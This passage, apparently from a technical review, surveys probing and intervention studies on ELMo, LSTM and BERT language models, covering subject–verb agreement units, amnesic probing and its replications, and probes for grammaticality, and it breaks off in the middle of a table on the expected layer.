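Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equal number of ordinary examples. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%.

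With an encoder that averages LSTM states, the probe scored 82.8% after past-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Much of the information the probe read came from the GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, the score for an encoder trained on all the data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and the past-only version again did about as well as the ordinary one.

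The experiment shows that a probe can score above 80% on a property the training task doesn't require. The match between the two encoders is less informative, because there is no evidence that tense matters much in the ordinary data either.

A second experiment used artificial strings of letters. The encoder had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and half of the strings also had a "c" at a random later position. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe detected it well above chance. Encoders with smaller vectors kept less information about the "c".

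Information about tense and number is useful in many more ways for predicting words than for judging pairs of sentences, so these results don't show that a language model leaves it unused.

### Correcting an LSTM in the middle of a sentence

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, even when another noun stands between them. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", a language model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest". In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied this choice in a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer. Other researchers had trained the LSTM to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

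They first trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's states at every word of the sentence. The probe on the second layer's hidden state averaged 90% accuracy in sentences where the LSTM predicted the correct verb form, and 62% where it predicted the wrong one. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the number was already harder to read at the subject, before any other noun could interfere.

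Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at the subject:

1. Run the LSTM up to the subject and stop.
2. Let a probe predict the verb's number from each layer's hidden state and memory cell, and compute the error $E$ against the correct answer.
3. Move each state $h$ a small step in the direction that lowers the error, $h\leftarrow h-0.5\,\partial E/\partial h$.
4. Let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence from the changed states.

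In the example above, the LSTM at first slightly preferred "suggest". After the correction, the log probability of "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while that of "suggests" hardly changed. The probabilities of the words in between stayed almost the same.

The share of correct verb choices rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions, which replace the words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The first gain is three of only 41 sentences. The second, 18 of 369, is better evidence, although all the nonsense sentences are variants of the same 41.

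The correction requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve a language model. But it shows that the LSTM uses at least some of the information the probes read, because changing unused information would not have affected its choices. Most of the wrong choices remained wrong after the correction.

### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched the same network for the units responsible for agreement. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on agreement in sentences built from templates, with 600 sentences per condition. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy on the hardest sentences to around chance when zeroed.

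| Sentences | Full network (%) | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets… | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet… | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |
| Natural Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | little change |

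Unit 776 carries grammatical number for plural subjects, and unit 988 carries it for singular ones. Removing either unit lowers accuracy by less than 10 points when the verb directly follows its subject, so the network must have another source of number information for these easy cases.

Two units reliably carry the subject's number across another noun. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the other units at the moment the subject appeared, and it could read the subject's number for the next few words. But in sentences such as "the boy near the cars", where the nouns differ in number, the probe predicted the opposite number once the second noun appeared, because these units follow the most recent noun. Ten of them have strong connections to the verb forms in the output, and removing those ten damaged agreement in the easy sentences. The network therefore uses number information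 from both groups of units, though they track different nouns. A single score from a probe trained on the whole layer would not reveal this difference.

The two units store number using the LSTM's gates. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject until the verb, even across a relative clause that contains its own verb. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units up and their input gates down, which preserves the stored number. These connections are among the strongest of their kind in the network. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that syntactic structure controls how long the network stores number. The causal evidence for this control is weaker because they removed unit 1150 only together with other units that track syntactic depth. Removing the group significantly lowered accuracy in most of the harder conditions.

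Both studies found grammatical number most accessible in the upper layer, whereas most syntactic probes on ELMo did best at layer 1. These results may be compatible, because the upper layer feeds the softmax that chooses the next word, and choosing the right verb form requires the subject's number to be available there.

### Removing a property from BERT

Single units are easy to target, but a network can also spread a property over many units. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed whole properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words.

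Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, starts from a linear probe. If the probe uses the direction $w$ to detect a property, the method subtracts the part of each vector $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h'=h-\frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

For an invented vector $h=(2,\,1,\,3)$ and a probe with $w=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$, the probe's score is $w^{\top}h=2$. Because $w$ has length 1, the projected vector is $(2,1,3)-2\times(0.6,0.8,0)=(0.8,\,-0.6,\,3)$. It scores $0.48-0.48=0$, as does every other projected vector, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the method trains one on the changed vectors, projects again, and repeats until a probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label. With 41 labels, each round removes up to 41 directions.

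Removing any directions could harm BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
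|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. A probe finds them far more often than chance, yet removing them does no harm. They may still matter in lower layers, because removing them from BERT's middle layers did more harm when the model had to fill in hidden words.

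Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words. That result depends on raw accuracy, which is high for named entities mainly because most words aren't part of one. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage to word prediction from removing each property. Six properties are too few to settle whether the two are related. Removing more directions also always did more damage, so these figures can't show which property matters most, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

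In this test BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which explains the 94%. In a second version, closer to ELMo's task, the word was hidden and accuracy was 57.0%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was mostly on grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". Part-of-speech information evidently helps BERT predict that a grammatical word belongs in the gap.

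### What else does removal destroy?

Removing 738 of a vector's 768 directions leaves very little of it. Removing even a few directions can affect more than the target property, because a probe learns from any feature that correlates with the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave weight to other features even in a setting designed to be as favourable as possible.

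To check whether the projection had removed other information too, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so in that case the projection had removed more than the labels.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection finds the difference between the average vector of the words with that label and the average of all the others, and removes that one direction. LEACE also removes one direction per label here, and is proven to leave no linear trace of the property. Both lowered probe accuracy about as much as repeated projection did. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted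 correctly, again with the words visible.

| What was removed | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Property, by repeated projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equally many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

In this replication, removing random directions did more harm than repeated projection for two of the three properties, so the large losses from repeated projection on those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, removing the property always caused a loss of several points, while removing equally many random directions had almost no effect. BERT therefore uses these properties, but much less than it appeared to in the original results. For dependency labels, the loss shrinks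 from 87 points to between 7 and 15.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the second method, reports the same pattern for models that predict text from left to right. Removing part-of-speech information made their predictions much worse, but an older removal method would have exaggerated the effect. All these methods remove only what a linear probe can read, so the network may still hold the property in another form. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers could partly recover information removed from earlier ones.

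### Flipping a property instead of deleting it

Deleting number also produces a vector unlike any the network has processed, because every English subject is either singular or plural. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, which instead moves a vector across the probe's boundary. When they changed BERT's vectors to indicate that a word was inside or outside a relative clause, the model's choice of verb form shifted as English grammar would predict. The effect carried over to a considerable extent from one type of relative clause to another.

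*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared flipping and deletion on BERT's subject–verb agreement. Separately trained probes measured how completely each method changed the subject's number and how well it preserved the number of another noun nearby, both on scales from 0 to 1. In the last layer, AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. Repeated projection scored 0.33 and 0.78, so it preserved the other noun's number slightly better but mostly failed to delete the subject's.

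Canby and colleagues flipped the subject's number in BERT's last-layer vector for the masked verb, and accuracy on verb forms fell from 98.6% almost to zero. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the information, but it isn't surprising, because so close to the output the subject's number is nearly the same thing as the verb form BERT is about to predict.

### Encoding probes and sparse features

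In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to reconstruct a network's vectors from known properties of the text. They then leave out one group of properties, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. These increases are on one scale, unlike the accuracies of ordinary probes, and they show what a property adds beyond others that correlate with it.

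For BERT, the properties included syntactic labels and static word embeddings. Leaving out either made the reconstruction worse at every layer, so the syntax in BERT's vectors isn't just a by-product of word identity. Leaving out the word embeddings had the larger effect. In a speech network trained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

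Encoding probes measure how much of a vector a property accounts for. As Shen and colleagues point out, this is different from whether the network uses that property. In the two-value example at the start, multiplying the capital-letter value by 100 would make it account for nearly all the variance, but it would still have no effect on the predictions.

Other recent studies intervene on sparse features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that signal grammatical errors in six models from the GPT-2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3.5 families. They used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ in one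 word, and selected the features that were more active in the ungrammatical sentence.

If such features lower the probability of errors, setting them to zero should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Zeroing often did make ungrammatical sentences more probable. But of 13 grammatical phenomena, only two in GPT-2 met all three conditions in the same layer, and only one of those results was statistically significant. The two Qwen models had one each, neither significant, and the Gemma models had none. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, zeroing the features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features were hardly specific to errors.

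The autoencoders may have missed the right features, as Hardy and Padó acknowledge. A network could also use grammar without an error detector. For instance, the number units in the LSTM raise the probability of the correct verb form, which does not require flagging the wrong one.

Sparse features can also separate the information a model uses from the information it doesn't use within a single property. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in the small model Pythia-70m affect the verb. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split for concepts such as truthfulness in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Removing features that both the probe and the model used reversed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random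 ones.

### The nearest experiment on ELMo

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, set some of ELMo's values to zero, but only in the input to a probe. Their linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.5% accuracy from all 3,072 values of ELMo's three layers. When they kept only the 20% of values that the probe weighted most heavily and zeroed the rest, it scored 83.0%, compared with 30.8% for a random 20%. A new probe trained on 368 values reached 96.2%. For CCG supertags, a probe needed about a third of the values to come equally close to the full score.

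These results show how concentrated the information is, but not whether ELMo uses it, because the zeroed values never went back into the network. A direct test would remove part-of-speech information from layer 1, run layer 2 and the softmax on the changed vectors, and compare the rise in perplexity with the rise from removing random directions.

The lack of such a test matters less for ELMo's practical purpose, which was to supply vectors to other programs. A parser trained on those vectors can use any information they contain, even if ELMo does not use it in its own predictions.

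## Is next-word prediction enough to produce this structure?

ELMo is trained only on words, with an objective that makes no reference to nouns, subjects or phrases, yet a probe can read such labels from its vectors afterwards. The claim is therefore that learning to predict neighbouring words makes grammatical distinctions easy to extract. This doesn't imply that the network itself sorts words into linguists' categories. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, concludes that a network can learn a substantial amount about long-distance agreement from word prediction alone, without syntactic labels or any link between words and the world.

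### Why prediction rewards grammar

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Knowing parts of speech helps predict the second word, since a noun or an adjective can follow "the" but a verb rarely does. After "cabinet", a verb is likely, and its form depends on "keys", so a model must have kept the information that "keys" is plural to predict "are". It must also treat "to the cabinet" as a phrase inside the subject, or it will mistake "cabinet" for the subject and predict "is".

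Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "is" and "are" a combined probability of 0.3 at this point. If it ignores the subject, it can only split this according to how common singular and plural subjects are. In Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia data, 32% of subjects are plural, so "are" would get 0.096. A model that has tracked "keys" might give "are" 98% of the total, or 0.294, which lowers the penalty for "are" from $-\ln 0.096=2.34$ to $-\ln 0.294=1.22$.

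That is a large saving on one word, but such words are rare. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) estimate that the long-distance constructions they studied occur on average in 0.8% of sentences even in Hebrew, where they are most common. If a model saved 1.12 once in every 125 sentences of 20 words, its average penalty per word would fall by 0.00045, and ELMo's perplexity would improve from 39.7 to about 39.68. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) argue similarly that perplexity depends mainly on knowledge of meaning and common word combinations, because most sentences are simple. A network therefore has to learn agreement mostly from easy cases such as "the keys are" and apply it to the hard ones.

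### Four training tasks on the same text

If the structure comes from prediction, networks trained on the same text for another task should have less of it. Zhang and Bowman tested this with LSTMs of the same size, trained on text from the same sources. They compared a biLM with a network that translated English into German, a skip-thought network that predicted a neighbouring sentence, and an autoencoder that reproduced its input. The translation network had at most 5 million training sentences because each one needed a German version, while the others had up to 63 million. The table gives the accuracy of probes on each network's best layer.

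| Training task | Sentences (millions) | Part of speech (%) | CCG supertag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| biLM | 1 | 96.4 | 92.5 |
| Translation | 1 | 95.7 | 91.4 |
| biLM | 5 | 96.6 | 92.6 |
| Translation | 5 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| biLM | 63 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| Skip-thought | 63 | 95.6 | 90.3 |
| Autoencoder (its best size) | 15 | 93.1 | 84.5 |
| None (untrained LSTM) | 0 | 93.8 | 85.4 |

The training task evidently matters, not just exposure to text. The biLM trained on 1 million sentences beat the translation model trained on 5 million and the skip-thought and autoencoding models trained on 63 million. The autoencoder did slightly worse than the untrained network. To reproduce a sentence, a network needs only the identity and order of its words, so it can train on millions of sentences without making their grammar any easier to read from its representations.

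The advantage over translation is small, however. When each model is trained on 5 million sentences, the biLM leads by 0.6 points on parts of speech and 0.4 on supertags. The lead grows to 1.1 and 1.8 points when the probe gets only 1% of its training data. This makes the lead more credible, because the probe has less opportunity to memorise. In the comparison by Blevins and colleagues, a translation encoder did better than a language model on the largest constituents, though the two were trained on different text.

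Zhang and Bowman also point out that a language model has a separate training loss for every word. The other encoders learn only from a decoder's errors in producing a sentence. Since the probes also predict one label per word, this difference alone may favour the biLM. The experiment can't separate the benefit of predicting words from the benefit of getting feedback at every position.

### Twelve training tasks on one treebank

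Liu and colleagues compared training tasks using far less text. They trained the original ELMo architecture once for each of twelve tasks on the Penn Treebank, which has about 50,000 sentences. One task was bidirectional word prediction, and the other eleven used the treebank's labels, such as parts of speech, supertags or the links between words. They then used linear probes to measure how useful each layer was for nine target tasks. The table shows average scores for some of the networks.

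| Training task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, treebank | 66.5 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| CCG supertags, treebank | 56.7 | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| Parts of speech, treebank | 56.2 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| Conjuncts, treebank | 50.2 | 49.9 | 48.4 |
| None (untrained ELMo) | 52.1 | 39.3 | 39.4 |
| Word prediction, billion-word corpus | 64.4 | 79.1 | 77.7 |

Of the twelve training tasks, word prediction has the highest average score, but its best layer is layer 0, which uses no context. Liu and colleagues infer that the first transferable knowledge a language model learns is about individual words. Training on supertags, by contrast, made layer 1 nearly 8 points better than layer 0. With this amount of text, training on labels did more than word prediction to make the contextual layers useful.

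With the billion-word corpus, layer 1 beats layer 0 by almost 15 points. Layer 0 scores 2 points lower than in the treebank model, so the larger corpus helps only the contextual layers. Both models have the same architecture and objective, and both were trained on mostly news text. The amount of text is therefore the obvious explanation, which means the structure in ELMo's contextual layers depended on scale as well as on the objective.

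The treebank biLM may have learned something from context even though its average score is flat across layers. Its upper layers may have lost some information about the word itself while gaining information about the sentence, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. In the untrained network, scores drop by 13 points from layer 0 to layer 1, so training on the treebank was at least enough to prevent that drop.

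Training on labels also worked better than word prediction when the labels were closely related to the target task. Training on a treebank's labels for dependencies, supertags, phrases or semantic links gave better vectors for naming dependencies in web text than training to predict the treebank's words. The practical advantage of word prediction is that it can use unannotated text, which is far more plentiful.

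In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, a biLM's contextual layers reached 92.5% on supertags after training on 1 million sentences, about 21 points above layer 0. Training on 63 million added only 0.6 points. Most of the improvement in local syntax may therefore come between 50,000 and 1 million sentences, although the two studies used different networks, probes and target tasks.

### Choosing the right verb form

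A high probe score always leaves some doubt about how much the probe contributed. Agreement tests avoid this problem by using the language model's own predictions, such as its choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

Linzen and colleagues trained LSTMs with 50 units on 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia, only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. These networks were wrong in only 0.83% of cases, while an LSTM of the same size trained to predict words was wrong in 6.78%. Even that error rate makes its grasp of syntax look better than it is, because most sentences are easy. Networks trained to predict the verb's number from the nouns alone were wrong in only 4.2% to 4.5% of cases.

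The hard sentences contain an attractor, a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in the example. With one attractor, the small language model chose the wrong verb form 32.6% of the time. Linzen and colleagues then tried a much larger language model from Google, and its error rate was still 28.5%. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than a rule that always chooses the singular. The Google model closely resembles ELMo. Both are two-layer LSTMs trained on the same billion-word news corpus, but the Google model has twice as many units per layer. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction is not enough to teach a model syntax, and that more direct supervision is needed.

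Gulordava and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages, tried 68 settings per language, and kept the five models with the lowest perplexity, without using any information about agreement. To remove clues from meaning, they also tested the models on nonsense versions of each sentence. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

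The next table gives the percentage of correct choices when at least three words separate the two that must agree. For comparison, it includes an LSTM that sees only five words at a time.

| Language | Five-word LSTM, real sentences | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Full LSTM, real sentences | Full LSTM, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Italian | 81.8 | 78.0 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
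| Hebrew | 90.9 | 77.5 | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 91.5 | 85.7 | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only 2 to 3 points better than the LSTM. The LSTM's accuracy on nonsense is hard to explain unless it learned some grammar. The Russian and Hebrew scores are weaker evidence, since the five-word LSTM comes within about 5 points of the full one. The English scores, where distant context helps most, come from only 41 original sentences and their variants.

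The LSTM also did far better than Google's model on Linzen and colleagues' test, although it was much smaller and was trained on about a ninth as much text. So a larger model trained on more text doesn't always handle agreement better. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning but leave the exact cause open. The LSTM may also have benefited because its training text and the test both came from Wikipedia, while Google's model was trained on news.

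Across the 68 settings, models with lower perplexity were better at agreement, with correlations ranging from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. Gulordava and colleagues take this to mean that syntactic ability is part of what makes a language model good. Larger models tend to do better on both measures, though, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Marvin and Linzen cite an exception, a network based only on attention that had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement cases.

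### Where the LSTM failed

Marvin and Linzen built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, and a model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. They tested an LSTM with the same layer sizes and training text as Gulordava and colleagues' English models, and a second LSTM that also learned to predict CCG supertags.

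| Test and correct sentence | LSTM (%) | LSTM with supertags (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent verb: "The author laughs" | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Clause inside another: "The bankers knew the officer smiles" | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Across a phrase: "The farmer near the parents smiles" | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| Across a relative clause: "The farmer that the parents love swims" | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| Reflexive: "The senators embarrassed themselves" | 83 | 86 | 96 |
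| Reflexive across a relative clause: "The manager that the architects like doubted himself" | 55 | 56 | 87 |
| Negation: "No students have ever lived here" | 40 | 48 | 98 |

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports a suspicion that such networks rely on shallow rules, such as giving every verb the number of the first noun. The second row counts against that rule, because "smiles" has to agree with "officer", not "bankers". But the LSTM fails when a phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb. Adding supertags helps, which suggests that the network could learn more syntax than it learned from word prediction.

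The 57% in the third row is puzzling because Lakretz and colleagues found that one of Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs got 87% or more correct on very similar sentences, such as "The boy near the cars greets". Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was probably less well trained. Its perplexity was 78.7, against 52.1 for Gulordava and colleagues' English models, even though simple models that count five-word sequences had similar perplexities in the two studies (157.5 and 168.9). Some of the failures in the table may therefore be due to one training run and not to word prediction in general.

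The negation test also has a flaw. The wrong sentence begins with "Most students", which is presumably a more common phrase than "No students", and this can outweigh the grammatical error that follows. Marvin and Linzen found that the LSTM did assign "ever" a lower probability in the wrong sentence, but the difference was too small to make that sentence less probable than the correct one.

Performance also varied by verb. Even when the verb directly followed its subject, the LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) separates two questions that agreement tests usually mix: whether a model can inflect any verb correctly, and whether the verbs it is likely to produce are correct. The usual tests overestimate models' ability to inflect any verb, and models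 score up to 40% better on verbs to which they assign high probability in the context. One would expect this if training rewards correct grammar only in proportion to how often it matters.

### What an LSTM can store and what it learns

These failures could mean that an LSTM lacks the memory for nested sentences. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, prove that it doesn't need much. They represent nesting by strings of brackets, in which each opening bracket of a given type needs a matching closing bracket, as a subject needs a matching verb. In natural language, clauses rarely nest more than three deep, so they limit the depth to $m$. With $k$ types of bracket, an LSTM with

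$$3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil-m$$

hidden units can produce exactly the well-formed strings. For 100,000 types and a depth of 3, that is $3\times3\times17-3=150$ units. Earlier constructions with a separate unit for every possible memory state would have needed about $10^{20}$.

The proof divides the memory cell into $m$ slots and uses them as a stack. At an opening bracket, the input gate writes the bracket's type into the first empty slot, while the forget gate keeps the others. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last filled slot. The output gate passes on only the top slot, so the output identifies which bracket may close next. Singular and plural are two types, so the formula gives 6 units at a depth of 3.

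Real sentences are harder because the network must also recognise which words open and close a dependency. But an LSTM with 650 units per layer has ample memory, so its errors across a relative clause probably come from what it learned.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their formula prescribes, with up to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million symbols of training, the networks closed brackets with an error below 0.0001, even in strings longer than any they had trained on. Next-symbol prediction can therefore teach a network to track nesting when nearly every symbol depends on it. English text provides much weaker training in this, since a network can predict most words without tracking nested clauses.

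### Grammaticality in current models

Comparing probabilities is a limited test of grammaticality, because a grammatical sentence can still be improbable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example "The moons emerge." The sentence is grammatical, but people on Earth are much more likely to talk about one moon than about several, so it can be less probable than an ungrammatical string.

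Two studies from 2026 therefore returned to probes and looked for grammaticality in a model's vectors. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the copies using a model's vector for the last token. They then tested the probe on the much subtler errors in BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs covering 67 types of contrast. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, all without instruction tuning, so that the models' abilities came from predicting text.

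The probe identified the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for the models' own probabilities. On subject–verb agreement, it scored 88% to 97%, compared with 79% to 88% for the probabilities. The probe did worse than the probabilities when both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, so it isn't just detecting plausible sentences. The probabilities were also more accurate in all six models on ellipsis, where a sentence omits words the reader can supply.

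Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. If $\mu^1$ is the average vector of grammatical sentences and $\mu^0$ that of ungrammatical ones, the probe is the difference between them:

$$\theta=\mu^1-\mu^0$$

The probe classifies a centred vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta^{\top}x>0$. Li and Kim calculated $\theta$ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook. They counted a BLiMP contrast as detected if the probe beat one trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points. The share of contrasts detected rose with model size, from 13% in the smallest model to 94% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

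To check that the probe wasn't just detecting how probable a sentence was, they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The signal also appeared only from the word that made the sentence ungrammatical onward.

These results suggest that prediction can produce a fairly general distinction between good and bad sentences, at least in large models, but they don't establish that the models use this distinction. Hardy and Padó looked for features that lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences and found hardly any that met their criteria.

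### What "alone" leaves out

ELMo learned syntax with help from several things its designers gave it besides the word-prediction task. One is the spelling of each word, which probably accounts for some of its accuracy on parts of speech. Spelling isn't essential for learning agreement, though, since the LSTMs of Linzen and colleagues and of Gulordava and colleagues managed it with one learned vector per word and no access to the word's letters.

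Reading in both directions matters more for some tests than for others. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, a forward-only language model with the same total number of units reached 84.9% on supertags after 63 million sentences, compared with 93.1% for the biLM. The forward model scored slightly lower than even the untrained two-directional LSTM. A supertag often describes what comes after a word, which a forward model hasn't read yet, so much of the biLM's advantage on supertags may come from access to the rest of the sentence. Training still taught the forward model a good deal, since with 1% of the probe's data it scored 76.2%, compared with 62.0% for the untrained network.

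The training text also matters. News writers and editors mostly follow the rules of written English, so most of their sentences are examples of grammatical English. Less carefully edited text contains more errors, including agreement with the wrong noun, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Training a model to match such text encourages it to reproduce these errors. ELMo's corpus was also already divided into words and sentences.

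Finally, ELMo was trained on 0.8 billion words, and Wang and colleagues' models on between 2 and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Wang and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the same distinction from only as much text as a person might encounter.

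## Does the same order of layers appear in BERT and in later language models?

ELMo has only two contextual layers, too few to show much of an order, but BERT has 12 or 24, depending on its size. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) ran edge probing on both sizes. They reported that parts of speech come first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The pipeline in the title is older language software that ran separate programs in roughly this order, each using the output of the one before.

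Comparing BERT to such a pipeline can mean three different things:

- **An order on average.** Over many sentences, part-of-speech labels become readable at a lower layer than coreference does.
- **An order within one sentence.** The labels of each single sentence become readable in that sequence.
- **A sequence of processing steps.** The network works out semantic roles from a parse it has already computed.

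An average order may not hold in every sentence. Suppose parts of speech become readable at layer 2 in nine sentences and at layer 12 in a tenth, while semantic roles always become readable at layer 5. Parts of speech come first on average (layer 3 against layer 5), but not in the tenth sentence. Even if every sentence followed the same order, the network might compute roles directly from the words, without using parts of speech, and need more layers to do it.

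### Two ways to locate a task

The first measure, the centre of gravity, uses the weights of the scalar mix. If $s^{(\ell)}$ is the weight that a task's probe learns for layer $\ell$, it is

$$\bar E_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s^{(\ell)}$$

A high value means that the probe draws mostly on high layers.

The second measure, the expected layer, needs a series of probes. Probe $P^{(\ell)}$ receives a scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ only, so each probe has one more layer to draw on than the last. The gain from layer $\ell$ and the expected layer are

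$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)})-\mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),\qquad \bar E_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out everything the probe can label without context. The next table gives invented F1 scores for three tasks in an encoder with four contextual layers.

| Task | Layer 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Expected layer |
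|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 1.6 |
| B | 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 72 | 2.5 |
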